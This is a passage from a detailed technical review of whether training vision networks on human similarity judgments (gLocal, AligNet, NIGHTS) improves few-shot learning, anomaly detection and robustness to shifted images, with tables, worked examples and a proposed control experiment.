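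Networks trained on AligNet also matched more of the human choices on THINGS than any network trained on THINGS directly. This suggests that direct training led to overfitting, where a network learns its particular training examples instead of anything that carries over to new ones. THINGS has many human answers, but they concern only 1,854 photographs, each of which appears in about 7,600 answers. A network the size of ViT-B has about 47,000 adjustable weights per photograph, so it can learn where each one belongs without learning what makes an animal an animal. Lampinen and Greff add that networks trained this way forget many of their earlier skills, which fits the drop in one-shot accuracy. The teacher avoids these problems because its network is frozen and training changes only a strongly regularized transform.

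Still, a shortage of photographs may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers built AligNet with as few as a hundredth of the ImageNet images, or a hundredth of the triplets, most of the improvement in one-shot accuracy remained. A hundredth of ImageNet is about 13,000 photographs, which is more than THINGS has but not vastly more. The researchers suggest that two other differences could matter: THINGS triplets are random while AligNet's come from clusters, and the direct training used people's single choices instead of probabilities. Because all three differences were present at once, the test can't show which one caused the harm. Fine-tuning on the THINGS photographs with VICE's probabilities as targets would at least isolate the effect of using single choices.

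## Do networks trained on human judgments do better on shifted images?

Training on human similarity judgments helps most clearly when a network must recognise new kinds of familiar things, such as dog breeds missing from the labelled examples. It helps much less with damaged or redrawn pictures, on which the strongest network tested gained almost nothing or did slightly worse. The evidence comes from gLocal and AligNet, whose developers compared each network before and after this training. This is a better test than comparing different networks because the architecture and original training stay the same. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the human judgments, since AligNet's student networks also learn from a strong teacher network.

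### How to compare a network with itself

AligNet's training objective contains no class labels, so the fine-tuned network needs a new readout before it can name anything. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning as follows:

1. They froze the original network and the fine-tuned one.
2. They fitted a separate linear readout to each, using the same labelled pictures.
3. They tested both on the same new pictures and took the difference in accuracy.

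This test is fairly demanding when labels are plentiful, because the readout on the original network can then correct many badly weighted features by itself. The results may not hold when engineers retrain a whole network for a new task, since retraining could undo the changes or make them unnecessary.

The gLocal study also fitted readouts before and after, but a linear transform has less room to help. If a readout gives the transformed representation $Wx + b$ the score $v \cdot (Wx + b) + c$, we can rewrite this as

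$$(W^\top v) \cdot x + (v \cdot b + c),$$

which is a linear readout of the original representation $x$. Every readout available after the transform was therefore available before it. gLocal can only change which readout the fitting procedure finds, and that matters most when there are few labels or when the labelled pictures differ from the test pictures.

### Learning from a few pictures

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested gLocal on four versions of CLIP, using five labelled pictures per class. The table gives averages across the four networks, calculated from their results.

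| Task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 (13 broad groups, new subgroups) | 65.2% | 70.0% | +4.9 |
| Entity-30 (30 broad groups, new subgroups) | 63.3% | 65.9% | +2.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad groups | 63.1% | 64.7% | +1.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67.2% | 68.4% | +1.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 65.9% | 66.0% | +0.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 63.6% | 63.3% | −0.3 |

The broader the classes, the more gLocal helped. The two CIFAR-100 rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same pictures and differ mainly in how broad the labels are. Entity-13 and Entity-30 come from BREEDS, so they also involve a distribution shift. Five pictures can't show everything a broad class includes, and human similarities seem to help the readout generalize to the rest. Those similarities contain little that would help distinguish textures, and on DTD, a texture dataset, the two networks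 trained on LAION, a public collection of images with text, each lost about a point.

Networks trained only on ImageNet improved on the two Entity tasks but hardly at all on the others. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts people use to organise objects, in which case no reweighting could reveal them.

AligNet changes the whole network, so it doesn't have this limitation. With a single labelled picture per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. The datasets included birds, flowers, scenes, pets and land use seen from above. The largest relative gain was 2.7-fold, for DINOv2 on a dataset of pet breeds. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the original DINOv2 scored at most about 37% there.

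Many of these datasets require fine distinctions, which gLocal helped with very little. AligNet's teacher could supply some of that detail, because its similarities also reflect its own training on images and text. Even so, a fifth of the combinations didn't improve, and Muttenthaler and colleagues report that the overall effect was significant at the 5% level, which is modest evidence. Their summary figure shows some of the more favourable results, including a relative improvement of 123%, because it uses ViT-B, which gained a lot.

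### Spotting what doesn't belong

In anomaly detection, a program is given only normal pictures, say of cats, and then has to flag anything else. In the gLocal study, Muttenthaler and colleagues scored each new picture solely by its distance from its five nearest neighbours among the normal ones, treating more distant pictures as more suspicious. This method has no fitted readout to make up for poor similarities, so the transform should have a larger effect here than in classification.

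The score is the probability that the detector rates a random abnormal picture as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. One test treated each of CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups in turn as normal. In a shifted version, the detector trained on three of the normal group's five classes and was tested on the other two. For example, it might train on bears, leopards and lions, and then have to accept tigers and wolves as normal.

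| CLIP version | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% → 89.3% | 76.3% → 80.3% |
| ViT-L/14, original training data | 88.5% → 95.8% | 73.7% → 87.1% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 97.9% → 97.8% | 91.1% → 92.7% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 98.1% → 98.5% | 89.7% → 93.9% |

For the original ViT-L/14, gLocal cut the rate of wrong rankings under shift from about 26% to 13%. All four networks gained more points with the shift than without it, partly because they had more room to improve. On four other shifted tests built from BREEDS, gLocal lowered scores only for two networks on Living-17, which contains only living things and on which all the networks already scored above 94%.

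Muttenthaler and colleagues also report a new best result for CIFAR-100's broad groups without a shift, 98.5% against an earlier 97.3%. The same network scored 98.1% without the transform, so the transform accounts for only 0.4 of the 1.2-point improvement.

The naive transform, which had badly damaged few-shot learning, raised the original ViT-L/14's average anomaly detection score from 90.2% to 92.8%, and gLocal raised it to 95.2%. Judging whether something is an animal requires less detail than telling two animals apart, so a representation that has lost much of its detail can still detect anomalies reasonably well. Higher anomaly detection scores are therefore good evidence that the network's broad groupings improved, but weak evidence that it got better at recognition in general.

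### Unfamiliar breeds

BREEDS is the test that most closely matches the original argument for alignment. A readout learns the class "dog" from some breeds, such as Dalmatians and schnauzers, and then has to recognise other breeds, such as poodles and German shepherds, as dogs.

Suppose the readout has to separate dogs from sheep, and the network has only two features. One is positive for a doglike body and negative for a sheeplike one, and the other measures how woolly the coat is. Alignment doubles the first feature and halves the second. (All the numbers here are invented.)

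| Picture | Used to fit the readout? | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | Yes | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Schnauzer | Yes | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| Sheep | Yes | (−1, 3) | (−2, 1.5) |
| Poodle | No | (1, 4) | (2, 2) |

If the readout's boundary is halfway between the dog and the sheep that are closest to each other, here the schnauzer and the only sheep, a new picture gets the label of whichever one is nearer. Before alignment, the poodle is 3.0 from the schnauzer and 2.2 from the sheep, so the readout classifies it as a sheep. After alignment, the distances are 1.5 and 4.0, so the readout classifies it as a dog.

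Both readouts label all their training pictures correctly. In those pictures a woolly coat does predict that the animal is a sheep, so the first readout makes no errors that would correct its reliance on the wrong feature. More photographs of Dalmatians and schnauzers wouldn't change this. Alignment can therefore matter on BREEDS even with thousands of labels, which makes it different from few-shot learning.

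AligNet improved every network on all four BREEDS tests. The gains were especially large for ViT-B. Even SigLIP So400m, the network the teacher was based on, improved slightly when fine-tuned as a student.

However, AligNet's triplets come from all of ImageNet's training photographs, and BREEDS consists of ImageNet classes. So although the readout was not trained on poodles, the network was fine-tuned on photographs of them and on the teacher's judgments of what they resemble. In the original BREEDS experiments, no part of the network was trained on the test breeds. AligNet's results show that the network sensibly groups breeds it was trained on, which is easier than handling new ones.

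A ViT-B trained from scratch on AligNet triplets alone did about as well as the pretrained students on two of the BREEDS tests, Entity-13 and Entity-30. Yet it reached only about 27% on ImageNet with one labelled picture per class, compared with 56% for the base version of SigLIP. A network can evidently do well on the BREEDS tests while being poor at recognising things. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that these tests are closely related to what AligNet teaches.

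gLocal's gains on Entity-13 and Entity-30 are smaller but less open to this objection. Its human judgments covered only the THINGS objects, and it used ImageNet photographs only to keep each picture's neighbours as they were. The improvement on unfamiliar subgroups is therefore probably real, although AligNet's results may overstate how large it would be for things the network has never seen.

### Difficult, damaged and redrawn pictures

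For the ImageNet test sets, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted the readouts on ImageNet and tested them on its variants. Results were best on ImageNet-A, the set of unaltered photographs that a standard network got wrong. Every network in the paper's main comparison improved on it. CapPa, the captioning network, improved the most, by 9.5 percentage points, from roughly 16% to 25% accuracy.

The supplement gives average gains across networks for several of the test sets:

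| Test set | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 5.6 |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 1.8 |
| ImageNet ReaL (ordinary photographs, corrected labels) | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 1.4 |
| All ImageNet variants tested | 2.6 |

ImageNet-A raises the overall average considerably. Without it, the average gain would be about 2 points.

ImageNet ReaL keeps ImageNet's own test photographs and only corrects their labels, so it serves as a baseline with no distribution shift. The networks gained 1.5 points on it on average, about as much as on corruptions (ImageNet-C) and renditions (ImageNet-R), so these averages show hardly any robustness beyond the general improvement. The two SigLIP networks got slightly worse on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

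Even the gain on ImageNet-A may be mostly a side effect of better recognition in general, because accuracy on that set rises steeply as networks improve. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 networks, including two versions of ViT-B, one with ordinary training and one, MAE, that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. MAE was 7.2 points better on ImageNet ReaL and 26.1 points better on ImageNet-A, or 3.6 points for each point on ReaL. At that rate, AligNet's gain of 1.5 points on ReaL would go with 5.4 points on ImageNet-A, close to the 5.6 it achieved. Two networks are far too few to establish the rate, and MAE's training may have affected ImageNet-A in other ways. But researchers would need to calculate effective robustness for the aligned networks before treating the 5.6 points as a special benefit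 for difficult pictures.

An extra benefit on ImageNet-A is still plausible if, as suggested earlier, training on human judgments reduces the influence of the background. The small gain on corruptions is as expected, since people judged undamaged pictures. The result for renditions is more disappointing, since a network that groups things by kind might be expected to place a cartoon lizard near a photographed one. However, AligNet's triplets come from ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, so they would give the network little training in linking the two.

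Muttenthaler and colleagues interpret the results similarly. They think alignment gives networks clearer concepts but doesn't help when corruption or artistic style causes the mistake. Lampinen and Greff go further in their public summary, writing that alignment makes networks "better vision models overall". The averages loosely support that claim, but the summary omits the SigLIP losses and the small gains on corruptions and renditions.

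Other kinds of human data can also make a network more humanlike without making it more robust. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a ViT to attend to the parts of images that people look at. Accuracy stayed the same on ImageNet, on ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The results were between 89 and 243 times as likely if the original and fine-tuned versions were equally accurate as if they differed, which is strong evidence of no change. Eye movements are very different from similarity judgments, so this doesn't predict what AligNet should do.

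### Do better networks gain less?

Results from three networks trained on images and text suggest that alignment helps less as networks improve, so it may do little for the best ones. CLIP, the oldest and weakest, generally gained more from AligNet than SigLIP did but still performed worse. SigLIP2, a stronger successor from 2025, gained less than SigLIP. AligNet still improved SigLIP2 in most few-shot and BREEDS tests, but its effect on the ImageNet variants was negligible or negative.

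Even without AligNet, SigLIP2 was the most robust model overall in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of vision-language models. An engineer who needs to handle corrupted images would therefore do better to start with SigLIP2 than to align an older network, and has no clear reason to apply AligNet to it.

BREEDS shows the same pattern across a wider range of networks. The worse a network did before fine-tuning, the more it gained, from the untrained ViT-B at one end to SigLIP So400m at the other. Some of this is simple arithmetic. The gain is

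$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before},$$

so if fine-tuning brings all networks to about 80%, one that starts at 60% gains 20 points and one that starts at 75% gains 5. All the students learn from the same teacher and end up with similar representations, so we should expect their accuracies to converge.

Larger ViTs gained more than smaller ones. With ten labelled pictures per class, the average gain was 2.4 points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L. These networks were trained only on ImageNet, and the larger ones started out weaker. Before alignment, ViT-S did best on all four BREEDS tests and ViT-L did worst, and the larger networks also agreed less with people on THINGS. The larger networks therefore had more to gain, which fits the pattern of weaker networks improving more.

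After fine-tuning, the order reversed on all four tests, with ViT-L first and ViT-S last. ViT-L's low starting point can explain why it caught up with the others, but not why it overtook them. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that a larger network can more easily take in the new broad structure while keeping what it has already learned. If so, size helps a network benefit from alignment training, while good earlier training leaves less for alignment to fix. These effects work in opposite directions in a large, well-trained network, so we can't predict from the ViT results how much it would gain.

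gLocal's results fit this only in part. Among the CLIP networks with the ViT-L/14 architecture, the average anomaly score rose by 5.0 points for the version with the original training data and by 1.9 for the stronger one trained on LAION-2B. However, the weaker ResNet-50 also gained only 1.9 points. It may have had fewer useful features for the transform to bring out.

The ImageNet variants are another exception. The networks already trained on ImageNet improved least on them, although some of those networks were among the weakest. Fine-tuning with AligNet uses ImageNet photographs, which would be newer to a network like CapPa than to a ViT that has already learned their labels. Exposure to these photographs could explain why other networks gained more on test sets with the same classes. It can't account for the whole benefit, because the ImageNet-trained networks also got better at recognising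 ImageNet's classes from one example each.

Another possible explanation for the SigLIP2 result is that AligNet's teacher, which is built on the older SigLIP, adds little to a student that already does better in some respects. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest using the largest SigLIP2 as the teacher in future work. If the gains returned with a stronger teacher, the problem would be this version of AligNet rather than alignment itself.

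### Comparing AligNet with other robustness methods

The AligNet paper describes its improvements as comparable to state-of-the-art methods designed for OOD robustness. The claim rests on a table in the supplement, which combines Muttenthaler and colleagues' own results with figures from Liu and colleagues. The main figures, all for base-sized ViTs, are:

| Training | Source | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
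|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Liu | 75.7 | 11.3 | 32.8 | 34.3 |
| Adversarial | Liu | 73.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 | 36.6 |
| MAE | Liu | 83.6 | 37.4 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| CLIP | Liu | 68.4 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 29.3 |
| Ordinary, then AligNet | Muttenthaler | 77.6 | 15.2 | 40.2 | 72.3 |
| SigLIP, then AligNet | Muttenthaler | 82.8 | 37.0 | 81.4 | 74.8 |

Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT they had trained themselves, not the ordinary ViT in the first row, and the table doesn't include their network's scores before fine-tuning. The difference between 11.3 and 15.2 on ImageNet-A may therefore reflect differences in how the two groups trained and tested their networks, as well as the effect of AligNet.

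The table seems to show AligNet raising an ordinary ViT's ImageNet-C score from 34.3 to 72.3, a gain of 38 points, but the supplement's before-and-after comparison gives an average gain of 1.8. The two groups must have measured different things.

A likely reason is that researchers usually score ImageNet-C by error instead of accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe the standard measure, the mean corruption error:

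$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\text{error of the network on corruption } j}{\text{error of AlexNet on corruption } j}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of corruption types, and dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. If the figures were mCE, lower would be better, and MAE's 49.4 would be worse than the ordinary ViT's 34.3. That would be odd, because MAE did better on all four of the real-world shifts in the comparison. The figures may instead be 100 minus the mCE. In that case, if AlexNet got about 80% of the corrupted pictures wrong, a score of 34.3 would mean an error of $0.657 \times 80\% \approx 53\%$, or an accuracy of about 47%.

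Even 47% is far below 72.3%, so the scoring probably isn't the only difference. The aligned ViT's 72.3% is also only about five points below its accuracy on undamaged photographs. One possible explanation is that the test used milder corruptions. Whatever the reason, the ImageNet-C column can't support any conclusion about AligNet.

Comparing AligNet with adversarial training also makes the claim weaker than it sounds. Adversarial training protects a network against deliberate attacks, but Liu and colleagues found that it reduces robustness on most OOD test sets. On ImageNet-A, the adversarially trained ViT scored 8.8%, below the ordinary ViT's 11.3%, so outscoring it there is weak evidence of robustness. On ImageNet-R, the adversarially trained ViT scored 50.7%, about ten points more than the ordinary ViT with AligNet. The supplement is more cautious than the main text, saying only that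 AligNet is on average neither significantly better nor significantly worse than adversarial training.

MAE scores higher than the aligned ViT on ImageNet-A, 37.4% to 15.2%, and leads by almost ten points on ImageNet-R. But AligNet can be applied to a network that has already had another kind of training, as Muttenthaler and colleagues point out. SigLIP with AligNet has the highest ImageNet-R score in the table, 81.4%, but this is due to SigLIP's original training, since the SigLIP networks got slightly worse on that test set after fine-tuning.

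A fair comparison would apply each method to the same starting network, use the same readout and test images, and report the scores before and after.

### Tests by other researchers

Other researchers have begun to use the aligned networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues released. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet networks with their original versions and confirmed that the aligned ones agree more with people, matching 57.9% of human odd-one-out choices on average, up from 48.0%. They also better predicted activity in the visual area IT, where the average correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.40. In eight of the nine, the representation also became more "universal", which roughly means that more of it recurs in other vision networks.

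The ten-point rise in agreement is about half the average rise that Muttenthaler and colleagues found for their seven main students on THINGS, though the two studies tested different sets of networks. The 2026 comparison therefore gives independent support for the direction of the effect on agreement. The gains in accuracy on shifted images do not yet seem to have independent support, because the comparison measured agreement with people, brains and other networks, and no other group appears to have published before-and-after results for AligNet on BREEDS, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R.

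## Do the gains come from the human judgments or from the teacher model?

In one-shot learning, most of AligNet's gain comes from the teacher network and the way it trains the students. The human judgments add a small but fairly consistent improvement. On shifted images, the AligNet preprint compares the students only with their original versions, so nobody can yet say how much of the gain comes from each source. The students also learn from a strong teacher, train further on ImageNet photographs and see specially chosen triplets, and any of these could help by itself. Google DeepMind (2025) nevertheless announced that correcting the differences between networks and people "improves their robustness and ability to generalize".

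### The same teacher without human data

Muttenthaler and colleagues built a control, UnaligNet, that used no human odd-one-out choices. They left out the transform fitted to the THINGS choices, so the teacher was plain SigLIP So400m. They then drew triplets, computed the teacher's probabilities and trained the students as before.

They also fitted a linear transform to each frozen student, which uses human choices but no teacher. We can therefore compare four versions of each network. These are their scores on the coarse triplets of Levels, where all three pictures come from different categories:

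| Network | Original | Human choices only | Teacher only | Both (AligNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 41.8% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 57.8% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP, base version | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

The answer depends on the student. The teacher alone helps the ViTs, which were trained only on ImageNet, far more than the human choices alone do. For SigLIP, the human choices alone produce nearly the whole gain. DINOv2 gets worse when it learns from a teacher that was not fitted to human data, probably because it already scored well above that teacher's 50.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the teacher, since distillation can change every weight in the student.

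The teacher model accounts for a larger share of the gain on finer distinctions. Averaged over the seven main students, UnaligNet achieved 10.3 of the 23.0 points that AligNet gained on coarse triplets, but 5.9 of the 9.0 points on fine ones. This fits the THINGS choices, which lack fine distinctions. The human data also matter for uncertainty, since AligNet's uncertainty matched people's response times better than UnaligNet's for every student and every type of triplet.

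### One-shot learning

Leaving out the human data was bound to reduce agreement with people, so recognition is the more interesting test. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared AligNet and UnaligNet on 11 datasets, with one labelled picture per class. AligNet did better in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, and the overall difference was significant at the 1% level. But this difference was much smaller than the one between AligNet and the original networks, so they attribute most of AligNet's gain on this test to the teacher and the distillation.

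Even that small difference may not come entirely from what people find similar. Fitting the teacher to human choices also sets the scale of its similarities, because it has to reproduce probabilities such as 60%, 30% and 10%. An unfitted teacher's similarities aren't scaled this way, and if they covered only a narrow range, a temperature of 1 would produce nearly equal probabilities even for obvious triplets. The supplement lists a teacher temperature of 1 and no separate value for UnaligNet. Its students may therefore have learned from poorly scaled probabilities, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the contribution of the human judgments.

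The preprint and its supplement report UnaligNet results for one-shot learning and for agreement with people, but not for BREEDS, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R. **They therefore do not show how much of the OOD gain comes from the human judgments and how much from distillation.** The one-shot result is not a reliable guide, because the share due to human judgments could differ between tests. That share could be larger on BREEDS, which uses broad classes, where the human data change the similarities most. The ImageNet variants require finer distinctions, so their results may be closer to those for one-shot learning.

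The later comparison of nine AligNet networks has the same gap. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* compares each network only with its base version. Average universality rose from 0.203 to 0.258, and the paper concludes that alignment with human behaviour can make representations more universal. But all nine networks learned from a teacher built on the same SigLIP network, and learning from it could make their representations more typical of vision networks even without human data.

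### What the human data change

Muttenthaler and colleagues also checked how UnaligNet rearranges ViT-B's representations. Some of the reorganization by broad category happens without human data. An owl and a poodle, for example, moved 0.83 standard deviations closer together relative to other pairs, about as much as with AligNet. The two models differ mainly within narrow categories. Two golden retrievers would move closer together with AligNet, but 1.78 standard deviations further apart with UnaligNet.

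This may have some benefit, although they describe it as the opposite of what one would want. Ordinary classification training does little to preserve differences between photographs of the same class, and the teacher may restore some of them. With UnaligNet, ViT-B's score on fine triplets rose from 46.0% to 57.0%. Its score on class-boundary triplets also rose, so the looser categories did not become harder to tell apart.

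To find out which version people agree with, they ran a further experiment:

1. Within each ImageNet class, they found the pair of photographs that AligNet placed much closer together than UnaligNet did, and the pair for which the reverse was true.
2. They kept the 100 strongest disagreements in each direction.
3. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the content of each pair was, from 1 to 5, ignoring superficial visual features.

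All 49 raters gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet placed closer together. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and at −0.12 with UnaligNet's, though the negative correlation wasn't significant. The pairs that UnaligNet kept apart often showed the same kind of object in different styles, such as one photograph in colour and one in black and white.

Training on the human data thus seems to make the network ignore some differences in appearance. However, participants were told to ignore the features that UnaligNet apparently relied on, and the pairs were the most extreme disagreements for a single network. The experiment also measured similarity, not recognition. Ignoring colour and style should help with the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R, but confirming this would require testing UnaligNet on them.

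### The triplets and the photographs

The choice of triplets matters even when the teacher has learned from human judgments. In one-shot learning, triplets drawn from clusters and from ImageNet classes worked equally well, and random triplets did worse. With 1,000 classes of about equal size, only about 0.3% of random triplets contain two photographs of the same class, so a student trained on them rarely compares similar things. The human judgments alone therefore can't produce AligNet's full gain.

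The number of triplets matters more than the number of photographs, but using only a hundredth of either preserves most of the one-shot gain. The gain is therefore unlikely to come mainly from training on more of ImageNet. However, a hundredth of ImageNet is still about 13 photographs per class, which covers every kind of object in the dataset.

The ViT-B trained from random weights shows how much a model can learn from the triplets without pretraining. It trained for a million steps with 1,024 triplets each, or roughly a hundred passes through the ten million triplets. It nearly matched the pretrained students on BREEDS, though the gap was slightly larger on Living-17 and Non-living-26 than on the Entity tests. On the ImageNet variants, it remained far behind them.

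AligNet's triplets therefore contain most of what a network needs for BREEDS, while good results on the ImageNet variants depend heavily on earlier training. This result doesn't show whether the useful information in the triplets came from people or from SigLIP, but training the same network from scratch on UnaligNet would.

### Evidence for a human contribution on BREEDS

SigLIP So400m improves on all four BREEDS tests when it trains on triplets labelled by a transformed version of itself. It couldn't learn anything this way from an exact copy of itself, since the loss would already be zero. The teacher differs from the student because of the transform, which comes from human choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues take the improvement as suggestive evidence that the human data matter more than the teacher on BREEDS. This is the best such evidence AligNet provides, although the gain is small.

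The result isn't conclusive, because the teacher and student also use different temperatures, 1 and 100. Given the same similarities, the student's probabilities would be much closer to an even split than the teacher's, so training would push the student's similarities further apart even without the transform. This resembles self-training, in which a network labels new pictures and then trains on those labels. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) found that self-training, without any similarity judgments, raised accuracy on the unfamiliar subgroups of Living-17 from 60.3% to 71.3%, and on those of Entity-30 from 55.8% to 66.4%.

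Some students also do better than the teacher on Entity-30, which Muttenthaler and colleagues count as further evidence. This is less convincing, because students can surpass their teacher without human data. The seven UnaligNet students matched between 46.4% and 50.0% of the human choices in THINGS, while the unfitted teacher matched 44.2%. The ImageNet-trained ViTs were also trained on labels for the subgroups that BREEDS treats as unfamiliar.

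gLocal provides separate support. It has no teacher network, so distillation can't explain why it improved five-shot accuracy on Entity-13 and Entity-30. It is still possible that any transform that strengthens broad categories would have worked as well, whether or not it came from people.

### Are the unfamiliar breeds really unfamiliar?

AligNet fine-tunes its students on photographs of the subgroups that are meant to be unfamiliar in the BREEDS tests. In Living-17, for example, the "dog" class contains bloodhounds and Pekinese in the training set and Great Pyrenees and papillons in the test set.

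Santurkar and colleagues kept ImageNet's split between training and test photographs, so the student isn't fine-tuned on the test photographs, but it is fine-tuned on about 1,300 other photographs of papillons. Each photograph appears in an average of 23 triplets, so papillons appear about 30,000 times, each time with the teacher's probabilities for what the papillon resembles. The student never gets the label "dog", but if the teacher places papillons near bloodhounds, a readout trained on bloodhounds will probably classify papillons as dogs too.

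Whether this overlap inflates AligNet's results is an inference, since none of the AligNet experiments removed it. But there is good evidence that unlabelled pictures of the test subgroups can help a lot. Garg and colleagues trained networks from scratch to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture, using unlabelled pictures from both the training and the test subgroups. They then fitted a classifier using labels for the training subgroups only. Compared with ordinary training on the labelled pictures, accuracy on the test subgroups rose as follows:

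| Test | Labelled pictures only | With unlabelled pictures of both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Entity-30 | 55.8% | 66.0% |
| Living-17 | 60.3% | 74.1% |
| Non-living-26 | 45.5% | 57.0% |

When the AligNet researchers left the test subgroups out of this first stage, the benefit shrank, so they conclude that the training method alone doesn't explain it. They also avoided networks already trained on ImageNet, because that training would have confounded the results. When a network trains on pictures from the test subgroups without their labels, researchers call it unsupervised domain adaptation, because the network adapts to a new kind of picture without being told what it shows. *Beyond Separability* (2022) also uses BREEDS to test domain adaptation and trains on both sets of pictures together. AligNet's BREEDS results are closer to a test of domain adaptation than to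 a test on things the network has never seen.

ViT-B's gains on BREEDS were especially large, even though it had already trained on all of the photographs, with labels. Exposure to the photographs therefore can't be the whole explanation. The teacher model added information about which subgroups belong together. A network like CapPa, which learned from other images, could benefit from both the photographs and this information.

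The overlap is less of a problem for comparing AligNet with UnaligNet, because both use ImageNet photographs of the same subgroups. The overlap could raise both scores without creating a difference between them. So BREEDS can help show whether the human judgments contribute anything, even though it is a poor measure of how well AligNet prepares a network for new subgroups.

### Separating the human contribution

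A useful first step would be cheap. Muttenthaler and colleagues have already trained the UnaligNet students, so testing them on BREEDS and the ImageNet variants would require only new readouts. The total gain could then be split into two parts:

$$\underbrace{a_{\text{AligNet}} - a_{\text{original}}}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{UnaligNet}} - a_{\text{original}})}_{\text{teacher and fine-tuning}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{AligNet}} - a_{\text{UnaligNet}})}_{\text{fit to human choices}},$$

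where $a$ is accuracy on the shifted images. If a network went from 60% to 68% with UnaligNet and to 70% with AligNet (invented numbers), the fit to human choices would account for 2 of the 10 points.

A stricter experiment would also deal with the temperature, the triplets and the overlap with BREEDS:

1. Remove the BREEDS test subgroups from the fine-tuning photographs. For Entity-13 alone, that is 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At least one student should have had no earlier training on them either.
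2. Draw the triplets once, using class labels, and give every student the same ones. The human data can then affect only the teacher's probabilities, not the choice of triplets.
3. Label the triplets with the four versions of the teacher described below, and adjust their temperatures so that their probabilities are equally clear-cut on average.
4. Fine-tune each student several times with different random seeds, and put the same effort into choosing the settings for each teacher.
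5. Fit the same kind of readout to every student, and test it on BREEDS, the ImageNet variants and ordinary ImageNet photographs. The readout matters because, in *Beyond Separability*, changing only the way the classifier was fitted raised accuracy on Living-17's test subgroups from 54.7% to as much as 72.0%.

The four versions of the teacher would be:

| Teacher | What it controls for |
|---|---|
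| SigLIP without a transform | Distillation and further training |
| SigLIP fitted to human choices with the object names shuffled | The effect of fitting any transform |
| SigLIP fitted to a few broad categories | Knowledge of broad categories alone |
| SigLIP fitted to the real human choices | – |

Shuffling the names would, for example, assign to the teapot all the answers that people gave about the aardvark. There would be as many answers as before, and they would be just as consistent, but they would be wrong about which things are similar.

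The teacher fitted to broad categories is needed because networks that Mehta and Bonner trained on only a few broad classes, without similarity judgments, agreed closely with people. To build it, researchers could label each THINGS object as natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, and generate artificial odd-one-out answers from those labels. If this teacher improved robustness as much as the one fitted to real human choices, a few broad labels could replace millions of similarity judgments for that purpose. If the real choices helped more, the difference would measure what people's judgments add beyond those categories.

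## Which kinds of human judgment help, and which tasks get worse?

gLocal and AligNet both learn from the THINGS choices, which mostly show which broad kinds of thing people group together. People can also judge how alike two pictures look, or disagree about what a blurry picture shows, and training on these judgments has different effects. Judgments of appearance make networks better at counting objects and at finding the same item in another photograph, but usually worse at naming what a photograph shows. Training on people's disagreement about labels mainly makes networks less confident when they are wrong.

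### Training on how pictures look

Each NIGHTS triplet has a reference image and two alternatives that show roughly the same content but differ from the reference in pose, layout, shape, colour or the number of objects. Fu and colleagues collected human similarity judgments on these triplets and used them to train DreamSim, a measure of image similarity. In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, Sundaram and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same training improves a network's performance on other tasks.

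They used five ViTs (DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SynCLR) and the combination of three of them that DreamSim uses. For each, they kept the original weights and learned a small correction to them. If $d$ is cosine distance and $x$ the reference picture, the loss for a triplet is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.05 - [\,d(x, x_{\text{other}}) - d(x, x_{\text{chosen}})\,]\bigr).$$

Suppose the picture that people chose is 0.30 from the reference and the other is 0.32 away. The gap is 0.02, which is 0.03 short of the 0.05 margin, so the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet has no effect on training. Unlike with AligNet's loss, the network doesn't learn how clear-cut a triplet is. It couldn't learn that from NIGHTS anyway, because the dataset contains only triplets on which all the raters agreed, with six to ten raters per triplet.

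Sundaram and colleagues then froze the networks and compared them with the originals. The clearest gains were in two tasks that rely on nearest neighbours:

- Counting: They estimated the number of objects in a picture from the most similar training pictures. The error fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. On Clevr-Count, which has computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, CLIP's average error fell from 1.09 objects to 0.81.
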